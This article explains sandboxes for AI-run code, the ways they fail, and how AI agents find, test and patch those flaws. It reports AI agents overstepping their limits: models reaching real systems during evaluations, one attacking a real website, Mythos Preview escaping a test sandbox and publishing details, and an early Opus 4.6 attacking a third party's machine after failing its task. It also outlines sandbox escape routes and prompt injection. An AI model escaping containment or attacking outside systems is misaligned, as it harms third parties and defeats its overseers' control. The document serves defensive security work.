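# Using AI agents to find and patch vulnerabilities in the sandboxes that run AI code

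## What is a sandbox for AI code, and where can it fail?

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which untrusted code runs with limited access to the network and to the host (the underlying machine and operating system). Web browsers have long used sandboxes to contain the scripts on web pages, and malware analysts open suspicious files in them. AI developers now need them too, because AI systems write and run programs, often before anyone has read the code. The sandbox keeps that code away from the developer's files, passwords and internal servers. Sandboxes are also software and have bugs, so AI developers and security teams have begun to use AI agents (language models that call tools and continue based on the results) to find the flaws, confirm them and write fixes.

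### Why AI systems run their own code

Language models produce text, which is a poor way to do arithmetic over a large table. *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* (Fisher, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked to analyze a data file. A model that answers directly will probably be imprecise or invent something, while an agent that writes and runs a short Python program has a better chance of getting the numbers right. Coding assistants also run the code they write, on a developer's laptop or a rented server. They write files, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that developers use AI in roughly 60% of their work. Docker sells sandboxes for these assistants, so it has a commercial interest in the figure.

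Training and evaluation use sandboxes in far greater numbers. When a developer trains a model on programming tasks, the model makes many attempts at each one, and a grading program has to run every attempt to score it. Evaluating what a model can do on a computer likewise requires giving it one. In a July 1, 2026 talk reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj described infrastructure for this work that lets agents run for long periods and lets researchers save, restore, or branch their sandboxes into several copies while a model searches for a solution.

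Fisher says all this code should be treated as untrusted because no human has audited it and because somebody may have manipulated the model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or log that the model reads and then follows. Bhardwaj added that even without an attacker, a model might "try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and seek access to root, the account with unlimited rights on a machine.

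Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, takes the strictest position. He assumes that once an injection succeeds, the adversary chooses everything the agent does next, and he requires every protection to hold anyway. He gives no measurements of how often attacks succeed, but his assumption is an old one in hosting, where providers have to plan for hostile customers.

### Forms of isolation

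To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Much of the difference between sandboxes is in which kernel handles those calls.

In the weakest arrangement, the agent runs code as an ordinary process on the host. The code runs at nearly full speed, and its system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Only the user account's permissions limit it, so it can read whatever the user can read, and a kernel flaw could give it access to the rest of the machine. Makers of coding assistants often add operating-system restrictions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has file and network limits that the kernel enforces, although the security company Sophos notes that the user has to switch them on.

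A container restricts the code inside it in three ways. Namespaces hide the host's other processes, files and networks, control groups cap how much processor time and memory the code can use, and a filter named seccomp blocks selected system calls. But the code still runs on the host's Linux kernel, a very large program in which one exploitable flaw is enough for an escape.

gVisor, which Google released as open-source software in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary application that implements much of the Linux system-call interface itself, so the code in the container makes its requests to gVisor and no longer deals with the host's kernel directly. An attacker would typically have to compromise gVisor first and then find a way from there into the host. The price is speed, mostly for programs that make many system calls.

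ChatGPT's data-analysis feature appears to work this way. In *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, the blogger pncnmnp (2026) asked ChatGPT to print its machine's start-up log and got back the joke messages that gVisor shows in place of a real log. The processor details also included a marker of virtualisation, so the blogger guesses that gVisor runs inside a virtual machine, which would mean that OpenAI combines two of these forms.

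A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware separates it from the host. Code that gains root inside the microVM, or takes over the guest kernel, still controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the layer that controls the virtualisation hardware), the virtual machine monitor (the host program that runs the guest), or the disks and network cards that this program emulates. Bhardwaj argued that microVMs are the clear choice for agents. He said they make the chain of exploits needed to escape much harder to build, but did not claim that escape was impossible. Kata Containers, an open-source project, offers the same design to people who manage their software as containers.

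WebAssembly takes a programming-language approach to isolation and has no fixed place on this ladder. A compiler translates the program into instructions for an abstract machine. The runtime that executes them gives the program a private block of memory and no system calls, only the functions that the host application provides. An escape requires a bug in the runtime or compiler, or a provided function that does more than it should. An attacker who exploits a runtime bug lands in the host process, so the damage depends on where the runtime sits. A WebAssembly sandbox addresses the code that a model writes, but not the poisoned tool output that it reads (Crosley, 2026).

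### The rest of the execution environment

Code with no outside access would be safe but of little use. An agent needs software packages, a code repository and perhaps a database, and someone has to allow access to them. The execution environment is the sandbox plus everything it depends on, and isolating the code is a small part of it. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme from March 2026, has seven layers, from compute isolation through files, network and credentials to logging.

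TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* scores the strength of each layer from 1 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the sandboxed program can ignore the restriction, and 4 if the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox. The article was written by the head of the software company Coder, who concedes that nearly all the scores so far come from reading product documentation, not from tests.

Network rules are the most obvious place for a sandbox to fail. The usual advice is to block everything except a short list of named destinations, but it is difficult to apply that list to every kind of traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs. The allowlist covered web traffic but not DNS, the service that turns names into addresses, and DNS lookups can carry data out. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes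 another flaw in the same product, which blocked one type of network message when it created a network but failed to reapply the block after a restart.

A package proxy downloads software libraries for a sandbox, so the sandbox needs no internet connection of its own, but the proxy still has one. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if code inside a sandbox can take over a service on the allowlist, it can reach whatever that service can reach. OpenAI's models did this through an internal package proxy in July 2026.

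Credentials raise a similar problem, because code with enough rights in a sandbox can read any key stored there. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, says that a microVM holding a customer's cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container holding the same ones. In April, the sandbox provider Daytona (2026) had to tell customers who had used its default sandbox image, which allowed administrator rights, to replace their API keys (the secret strings that identify a customer to an online service).

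A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox. The sandboxed program sends its request without the real key, and a proxy outside checks the request and adds the key before forwarding it. Cloudflare runs such a proxy on the same machine as the sandbox, and an operator can also program it to refuse whole categories of request, such as any that would change data.

Orchestration software starts sandboxes, spreads them over many machines and deletes them. Kubernetes is commonly used for this, and it can give each workload a token for talking to the cluster's control interface. Podala Narasimha would withhold that token from any sandbox that runs generated code. He would also use a fresh sandbox for every session, since a reused sandbox can carry contamination from one user to the next.

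The code editor, the version-control system Git and the build tools also run on the host, outside the sandbox, but read what comes out of it. They are easy to overlook because nobody installed them as part of a sandbox.

### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability is a defect that lets somebody do what a system's security rules forbid. When a vendor or researcher makes one public, it normally gets a CVE, an identifying number in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or uses before those who could fix it know about it, so it has no CVE or patch yet. A proof of concept is an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it.

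The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how much harm follows. A formula then turns the answers into a score, which is labeled medium from 4, high from 7, and critical from 9. Different assessors can reach different scores for the same flaw. Neutral scores are also getting harder to find, as Docker reports that NIST, the US standards institute, announced in April 2026 that it would score fewer of the entries in its national database.

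### Four classes of failure

The simplest class of failure is misconfiguration, where the software works as intended but its settings allow too much access. The security company BeyondTrust examined the code interpreter that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers for AI agents. Fisher reports that its setup toolkit came with a default role that could read all of a customer's file storage, fetch any stored secret, and fully access one AWS database service. The interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode also allowed DNS lookups. AWS said the behaviour was intended, so customers who want stricter isolation have to write a narrower role and choose a different network mode.

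In other cases the settings are right but the isolation layer fails to enforce them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes an example from August. An operator could attach a host folder to a Docker sandbox as read-only, but the product applied the restriction only inside the guest. The file-sharing layer underneath still accepted writes, so unprivileged code in the sandbox could change the operator's files without defeating the guest kernel or the hypervisor. This kind of flaw needs a patch that enforces the rule at the boundary itself, as do the two network flaws in the same product.

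A supporting service can fail even when the isolation holds. Docker Sandboxes keeps API keys on the host, and a broker inserts them into outgoing requests. The destinations come from a "kit", a packaged agent configuration that a developer may fetch from a third party. Since version 0.43.0, released on September 15, 2026, a developer who approves a kit's request for a key also approves a list of destinations, which the product saves.

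The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw discovered by Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs. When a request went out, the broker handling API keys checked only that some approval existed for the service, then sent the real key wherever the current version of the kit directed. The author of an approved kit could publish an update with a new destination and collect the key without another prompt to the developer. The log recorded an allowed connection but did not mention a key. Deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval.

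Thirteen built-in integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, shared the faulty code. Kennedy tested one of them with a dummy key, and no attacks were known when he published. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, which SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) dates to November 30. According to PCQuest, the new version enforces the approved destinations, and developers should also review old approvals and replace any key that may have leaked.

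The severity scores for this flaw depend heavily on judgement. Kennedy first rated it 9.3, which is critical, then lowered the score to 8.2 after deciding that the attack counts as local because the malicious kit is a file the developer fetches. Under the newer version of CVSS, he scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, and they disagree about whether damage to the account behind a stolen key should count.

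The last class is misplaced trust in what the sandbox produces. In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven escapes and boundary bypasses in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it, so the agent did not need to break the sandbox. A project folder contains many such files because developers use them to set how their tools build, test and launch the code.

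Four of the seven fit that description exactly. Three were in Cursor, which has fixed them. There, the agent could alter a Python environment that an editor extension then ran, Git settings in a folder that the sandbox's rules did not recognise as Git's, and a configuration file listing commands to run automatically. The fourth was in Antigravity, where the agent could alter a task file.

The remaining cases are more mixed. Codex accepted a Git command as harmless based on its name, without checking its arguments. OpenAI patched the flaw and paid a bounty. Antigravity's sandbox profile on macOS allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid, which looks more like a weak isolation layer than misplaced trust. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's background service, which runs on the developer's machine outside the sandbox and can do things the agent is not allowed to do.

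Not all the vendors accepted that these were flaws in their products. Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker must first trick the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. It did not patch the reported flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. That requirement seems to offer little protection, since people use coding agents in repositories they did not write.

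OpenAI had a better argument about the Docker service. Pillar Security says OpenAI paid for the report but declined to issue a CVE because its current permission model blocks connections to the service unless a user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already describes the risk.

Stronger isolation around the agent does not prevent this kind of failure. Docker's product uses microVMs, yet its security documentation warns that the agent works directly in the host's project folder by default, so the host's tools can run automatic Git commands and build files that the agent has altered. The Japanese outlet @IT, in its summary of the warning, mentions an option that gives the agent its own copy of the folder. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can trigger execution on the host, and running the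 helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Their company sells a product that monitors these handoffs, but the advice can be followed without it.

### An adversary who starts inside

For most software, an attacker's first serious obstacle is getting code to run on the target. For example, Zero Day Initiative's July 2026 advisory, *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), describes a sandbox profile that permitted too much, but notes that an attacker must first be able to execute low-privileged code within the sandbox. A sandbox for AI code provides that ability by design, so the attacker only has to find an escape.

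This makes severity scores an awkward guide to which flaws to fix first. CVSS lowers a flaw's score when the attacker needs local access and an existing foothold. The three Docker Sandboxes flaws involving DNS, the restart and the read-only folder require both, and each scores 5.7, or medium. A security team that fixes the highest scores first would reach them late, even though code inside the sandbox has local access and a foothold from the start. Cohen and colleagues observe that a model in this position can write files, run commands, retry after a failure and combine features in ways that a fixed policy's author did not foresee.

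## How does an agent search a sandbox's code and configuration for flaws?

A defender has an advantage over hostile code inside the sandbox because the defender has the source code of the isolation layer, the network rules and the start-up scripts, and agents can read all of it before anyone attacks. Developers usually run such a search through a harness, a program that gives the model tools, splits up the work and records the results. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has published an unusually detailed account of its harness. Cloudflare built it to examine all of its software, but the same stages apply to sandboxes.

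### Why one agent is not enough

Asking a coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository produces findings but covers very little, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes tests of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on more than fifty repositories. In a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully examines perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker could target before the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is full. The agent software then compresses the earlier part of the session, which can lose findings. A coding agent also pursues one hypothesis at a time. That suits fixing a bug, but vulnerability research consists of thousands of narrow investigations.

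Cloudflare's first improvement was a skill, a file of instructions for a coding agent. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the skill was about 450 lines long and took the agent through seven phases in one session. Three research agents mapped the code, and then one "hunter" agent for each class of attack tried to break it. Other agents tried to disprove the hunters' findings. The remaining phases were for writing up, re-checking and submitting the results.

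The skill found real bugs, but it had three limits. After about an hour, the context window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had found earlier. A crash meant starting over. A session in one repository also had no information about programs elsewhere that used that repository's code. This last limit especially affects sandboxes, because their boundary depends on a kernel, a container runtime (the program that sets up containers), network rules and proxies, which usually come from different projects.

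Cloudflare then made each phase a separate agent, coordinated by an orchestrator and backed by a database. Each agent uses less than a quarter of its context window. Every stage saves its results, so a crash loses only the task in progress. It took about six weeks to go from the first run of the skill to a scanner covering 128 repositories. Cloudflare advises other teams to start with a skill and add a stage only when not having it is slowing them down.

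### Inventory and threat model

The harness starts with a reconnaissance agent, which reads the repository from the top down and gives each subsystem to a subagent. Together they write an architecture document that covers the build commands, entry points, likely targets and trust boundaries (the points where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one). Every later agent gets this document, so it stays more focused.

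OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's "Defense Factory", where agents continuously look for and fix vulnerabilities. The agents start with an inventory of the systems OpenAI has running. They reconcile cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data into one list of assets, connect each exposed endpoint to its code and owner, and note the gaps.

Sandboxes need this kind of inventory because the boundary usually depends on things outside the repository, such as the host's kernel. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd describes a Linux kernel flaw named Copy Fail that lets any ordinary user become root. An AI system from the security company Theori found it in about an hour with a single prompt. Bugcrowd lists AI code-execution sandboxes among the most urgent cases because containers share the host's kernel. The flaw does not affect gVisor or Firecracker, Amazon's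 open-source virtual machine monitor for microVMs. An operator whose inventory records the kernel behind each sandbox can tell at once which hosts to patch first.

Cloudflare now sells a version of its harness that adds traffic records to the inventory. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the reconnaissance agent matches active routes to the code that handles them, and hunters can give more attention to routes that are busy or were recently attacked. Traffic can raise a finding's priority, but the evidence for the flaw must come from the source code. A sandbox operator could use a package proxy's logs in the same way.

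The next step is to write a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can already do and which boundaries must hold. Cloudflare's reconnaissance agent writes its own threat model. It has about ten built-in attack classes, including injection and memory corruption, and can invent others for the repository it is examining. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a similar step in a code-scanning product, where the user can edit the generated threat model. The instructions in OpenAI's *threat-model* call for the repository's actual architecture, attacker capabilities, trust boundaries and failure modes.

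An editable threat model is useful for AI sandboxes because a generic one may assume that the attacker starts outside the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), for example, describes a Firecracker flaw that requires root privileges in the guest, which code in an AI sandbox may already have.

Cloudflare's *security-audit-skill*, the published version of the original skill, does not count a missing second defence as a vulnerability if the first already stops the attack. This rule keeps a report on a web application short. But much of a sandbox's security comes from its layers, and an agent that follows the rule could discard a flaw in one layer because another still stops the attack. For a sandbox, the threat model should therefore list each layer as a separate boundary. Cloudflare's internal harness is closer to this, since its hunters deliberately over-report small weaknesses that an attacker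 might combine.

### Dividing up the search

Each hunting task pairs one class of attack with a hint about where to look. For example, a hunting agent might check one function for command injection, where an attacker's input runs as a shell command. The agent also receives information about which boundary lies above that function and what earlier agents have covered. Around fifty hunting agents run at once, each with a few subagents to explore the code.

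The attack classes in the published skill match the parts of a sandbox fairly well. The memory-safety file applies to a kernel or a virtual machine monitor. The cloud deployment file covers container settings and the orchestration software's permissions, and the data isolation file applies to the risk that one user's data survives in a reused sandbox. Another file covers local helpers and background services, the kind of route through which several coding agents could reach Docker on the developer's machine.

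Models tend to drift toward attack classes that have already worked for them. To counter this, Cloudflare divides each repository into a grid of areas and attack classes, and a "Gapfill" agent queues new tasks for thinly covered cells. If a hunter notices something interesting outside its task, it can start a sibling agent there and continue its own work. Siblings account for roughly 9% of all tasks, ranging from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model.

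Empty results need checking because a hunter that crashed can look the same as one that found no flaws. Service errors sometimes reached Cloudflare's orchestrator as ordinary text in a successful response, which made a failed task look finished. The harness now re-queues every hunter that reports no findings.

When the agents confirm a flaw in a shared library, a tracer checks each repository that uses the library. It uses an index of functions across all the repositories to determine whether an outside attacker's input can reach the flaw. If it can, the harness queues new hunting tasks for that repository. Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. For a sandbox, the tracer would have to start from data that the sandboxed code controls, such as a request to a package proxy that uses the flawed library.

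A much simpler design can also find serious bugs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic has the model rank every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Each agent then takes a different file, starting with the highest ranks, so that hundreds of agents are less likely to find the same bug. Each works in a container with no internet access. The method seems less suited to flaws between components, such as the one in Docker's credential broker.

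OpenAI's discovery stage gives agents the asset inventory, source code, a threat model and a security policy. The agents' findings join existing vulnerability reports in one pool. Cloudflare's pipeline has defined stages, whereas OpenAI does not prescribe an order for its scanning and analysis tools. A shared file, SECURITY.md, keeps what the agents learn about a system for later passes.

### What a finding must record

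Before a Cloudflare hunter agent can file a finding, it must state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. The required order of the fields enforces this. This requirement filters out reports that describe no actual flaw, such as a report that a user with write access to a database can write to it.

Cloudflare's *security-audit*, the main instruction file of the published skill, requires the agent to name the input that the attacker controls, the protection that should have stopped it, the person or resource affected and the concrete result. For a confirmed flaw, the agent must also identify the security invariant (a property that must always hold) and the smallest code change that would enforce it.

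Some findings depend on a fact that isn't in the repository, such as a firewall rule on the production host. The agent must not guess whether the rule exists. It marks the finding "needs_validation", names the missing fact and assigns no severity. Sandbox reviews are likely to produce many such findings because much of a sandbox's protection depends on how it is deployed.

The skill also keeps a coverage ledger of what the agents have examined. It marks the remaining work as planned, deferred, blocked or out of scope, so a reader cannot mistake an unexamined component for one in which the agents found no flaws.

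Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc* is a public record of a flaw that an unreleased Anthropic model found in runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes use by default to start containers. It is a link-following flaw, meaning that runc could follow a file-system link to a place it should not touch. Claude and an outside security firm rated its severity high, while runc's maintainer rated it medium. A separate agent or person still has to verify each flaw an agent reports before anyone acts on it.

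### Combining agents with older tools

Agents can also use testing tools that are much older than language models. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates those further. Functions deep inside a program rarely accept random data, so somebody has to write a fuzz driver, a small program that puts the data into the right form and calls the function. (Confusingly, fuzzing researchers call this a harness as well.)

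Models can do much of the tedious work of writing fuzz drivers. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that an improved method of generating drivers found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. But poor drivers waste time. *SAFuzz* (2026) criticises an earlier system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, for generic drivers that get the input rules wrong and so often cause crashes that are not real bugs.

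A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program when a developer compiles it. The checks stop the program when it reads or writes memory that it should not. Without them, the program keeps running after many memory errors, and the errors go unnoticed. An agent that suspects such an error can confirm it by triggering it and seeing the checks stop the program.

Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance by searching for dangerous patterns or following data through the program. Cloudflare connected Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, to its harness, but the hunters never used it in a month of runs. They read and ran the code instead. Cloudflare says quality improved most when it gave them a sandbox where they could compile fragments of code and crash them. Their not using Semgrep is weak evidence against static analysis in general, since the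 tracer depends on an index of functions and a map of dependencies. Agents can also do static analysis themselves. *SAFuzz* describes one such system, RepoAudit, as searching whole repositories for errors such as memory leaks.

Cloudflare notes that if the harness runs inside Docker, the hunters' sandbox starts only when the operator turns off seccomp and AppArmor, two of Docker's restrictions, for the outer container. Cloudflare presents this as a one-line fix, but it also weakens the container around code that the hunters are trying to crash, so it would be sensible to use a machine that holds nothing else of value. The published skill is stricter and forbids running the target's code unless the sandbox enforces a full set of controls.

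The US defence research agency DARPA encouraged work on such combinations through its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and patched flaws in open-source software without human help. The final took place in August 2025.

An agent searching a virtual machine monitor concentrates on the emulated devices, because the guest controls what it sends to them. Fuzzing works well on these devices. *NecoFuzz* (2025) tests a related target, hypervisors that let a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it. For every input, a control program starts a test machine, records which parts of the hypervisor's code ran and passes the record to the fuzzer. On the Xen hypervisor, the control program also searches the logs for failed internal checks and critical warnings.

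An agent can also read targeted parts of the code. In *Escaping the Guest*, researchers at the security company Cyera examined a virtual graphics device. They told the model to trace the path of execution instead of asking it to find bugs, because they believed models are good at following code.

Reading the code also helps with monitors written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors except in blocks marked "unsafe". Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in an unsafe operation of a production monitor written in a memory-safe language. A malicious guest could use it to write into the host process's memory, although the model failed to build a working exploit. Anthropic withheld the monitor's name because no patch existed. The same day, AWS announced patches for the Firecracker flaw, also an out-of-bounds write, and thanked Anthropic for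 reporting it, but its bulletin does not connect the two flaws.

Agents can expose gaps in older methods, as they did in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) describes a three-week search in which a multi-agent harness concentrated on the code generators and on unsafe Rust. It found eleven security flaws, including two critical sandbox escapes. Three of the flaws were in code that handles text strings, which Wasmtime's developers had fuzzed with valid strings but never with invalid ones. They concede that fuzzing with invalid strings might have found all three.

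One of the critical flaws was in a part of the compiler whose rules researchers had formally verified, meaning they had mathematically proved them correct. A later release introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the proof's model of the code. After the developers updated it, the verification detected the bug. In both cases an existing method could plausibly have caught the problem, but nobody had applied it to the right code. The developers now plan to extend their fuzzing and to verify every change to those rules.

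Container runtimes tend to fail in other ways. The runc runtime is mostly Go code, and Go prevents most memory errors, so AddressSanitizer has little to detect. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, describes three flaws that let a container bypass runc's limits on writing to files that expose Linux kernel settings. One involved a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. A fuzzer that only mutates inputs will rarely hit the right moment. An agent can look for a gap between a check and the action that relies on it, then write a test that repeats both many times. Static analysis can list every place where runc opens a file, so the agent can compare the places that do it safely with those that don't.

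A network policy is a list of rules, so it has no memory to corrupt. Fuzzing and AddressSanitizer are useful for testing the proxy or firewall that enforces it, but the rules need static analysis, in which a program reads the configuration and checks whether a particular property holds.

### Turning an invariant into a check

Take the invariant "no sandbox can open a connection to the internet". A script cannot test that sentence directly. The agent first has to break it down into facts about the configuration:

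- Every sandbox network blocks outgoing traffic by default, under both versions of the Internet Protocol (IPv4 and IPv6).
- Every exception names an internal destination.
- The rules cover all protocols, and the DNS server does not pass a sandbox's lookups on to the internet.
- After a restart, the rules are the same as when the network was new.
- Any allowed service with its own internet connection limits what a sandbox can make it fetch or send.

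The DNS and restart checks correspond to the two network flaws in Docker Sandboxes. For the last check, the agent has to examine the service's code and settings as well as the rules, so this check becomes a new search for flaws.

Other invariants are easier to translate. Cloudflare's published skill requires a sandbox to have no external network, only approved environment variables, a read-only copy of the target, and resource limits. These requirements can serve as invariants for any sandbox that runs AI code. Known flaws can supply further checks.

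| Invariant | Check on the configuration | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox holds no credentials | Start-up settings pass only approved variables | Keys in files or in a service the sandbox can reach |
| The sandbox cannot change the operator's files | The host shares the folder as read-only | Software that does not enforce the setting |
| The sandbox cannot exhaust the host | Limits exist for processor, memory, processes, disk and time | Limits that are too high when many sandboxes run |
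| No guest can use the Firecracker flaw | The version is fixed, or the affected option is off | A modified copy that lacks the fix |
| No container can use Copy Fail | The kernel has the patch, or seccomp blocks the affected interface | Other flaws in the shared kernel |

The Firecracker check is precise enough to write as a formula. AWS lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0 as affected, but only if the operator has turned on the PCI transport, an optional way of connecting virtual devices. A host therefore fails when

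PCI is on **and** (1.13.0 ≤ version ≤ 1.14.3 **or** version = 1.15.0).

A script can run this check on every host each day with almost no compute. The agent turns a security bulletin into a rule and finds where each setting is stored.

A check like this catches misconfiguration, but it does not show that the software enforces its settings. Docker Sandboxes would have passed the second check in the table despite its read-only flaw, because the setting was correct. To find that flaw, an agent would have to read the code that enforces the setting, or somebody would have to try writing to the folder from inside the sandbox.

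### How much repeated runs add

Cloudflare found that one run of its skill turned up about half the bugs that repeated runs found in total. How many more bugs each further run finds depends on how hard the individual bugs are to find.

Suppose each run finds a given bug with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance that all *n* runs miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected share of bugs found is the average of this last value over all the bugs. The table compares a codebase where every bug has *p* = 0.5 with one where half the bugs have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.1.

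| Runs | Every bug at 0.5 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |

After one run, the agents have found the same share of bugs in both codebases. After three runs, they have found nearly all the easy bugs in the mixed codebase but only about 27% of the hard ones. They need 14 runs to find 87.5% of all the bugs in that codebase.

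Cloudflare's experience looks more like the mixed case. It says a single run of the skill tended to find the simpler bugs, and re-runs keep finding new ones. But its figure of one half compares a single run with all the bugs its own runs found, and nobody knows how many bugs the code contains. If half the bugs had *p* = 0.5 and the other half had *p* = 0, one run would still find half of what many runs found, and no number of runs would find the rest. Cloudflare therefore declines to estimate how many bugs its harness misses.

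Repeated runs are also unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model with the same instructions probably has the same blind spots each time. Changing the model or the instructions may therefore help more than repeating the run. Cloudflare reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code. Its published skill uses the ledgers of earlier runs to direct new ones to the gaps, and in the full harness each extra Gapfill pass costs about half as much as the initial hunt. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* describes a mode that repeats the discovery pass before validating anything. This finds more candidates but takes more time and computing.

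In the Wasmtime search, returns diminished after the first week and no new security flaws appeared after the second. Few flaws may have remained, or this harness may have been unable to find the rest. The cost of a search is also hard to predict. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would find it.

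## How is a sandbox tested by a model placed inside it?

A developer can test whether a finished sandbox enforces its settings by putting a model inside it and telling the model to look for a way out. The developer can then fix any weaknesses before real work runs there. This is a form of agentic red teaming, meaning authorised attack testing by AI agents. The model tests the kernel, network rules and supporting services as they run, so it can find mistakes that aren't in the source code, such as a firewall rule that somebody forgot to switch on.

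### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic published a procedure for this on August 31, 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases, all involving an outside company's test environment. According to Cybersecurity360's *Claude raggiunge sistemi reali*, Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved. The models had internet access because somebody had left it open by mistake, not because they had broken out, and their prompts wrongly stated that they had none.

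In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. One of these practices is to have the model probe the sandbox before the evaluation begins.

The model starts with a static review, reading the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses without attacking anything. This step is the safest and takes the fewest resources, and it addresses the kind of mistake behind the July cases. OpenAI reported a similar incident at Irregular, the company that built the evaluations in Anthropic's cases. A misconfiguration gave OpenAI's models internet access, and one of them attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. A review of the network settings could plausibly have caught the misconfiguration.

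Next, the model tries to escape while people supervise it closely. The test environment should have no internet access, because a model that escapes could otherwise reach real systems. In an internal safety test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model got out, reached the internet, messaged the researcher overseeing the test and published details of what it had done.

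Anthropic recommends running the test inside a second sandbox if possible. The outer sandbox contains the model if it escapes from the inner one, and its logs record the escape whether or not the model reports it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) uses the same nested design for a benchmark. A different form of isolation would be sensible for the outer sandbox, since the same flaw could let a model out of two containers that share a kernel.

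The organisation should also instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds, which requires a working way to stop. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a January 2026 evaluation in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. The model tried and failed eight times to exit, kept looking for other ways to finish, and then attacked a third party's machine.

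Finally, the testing should ideally go on for a long time before any evaluation starts. Evaluators may repeat an evaluation thousands of times, which would give the model far more chances to find a flaw than a few escape attempts beforehand.

Two of Anthropic's other rules give a model less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. Evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If that claim is false, the model may doubt whether the systems it sees are real.

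Anthropic says it has used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Since July, it has moved high-risk internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation. It is also having pre-release models try to escape its virtualisation stack, the software that runs and isolates its virtual machines, so it can patch the weaknesses they find. It has not said how many attempts the models made or what they found.

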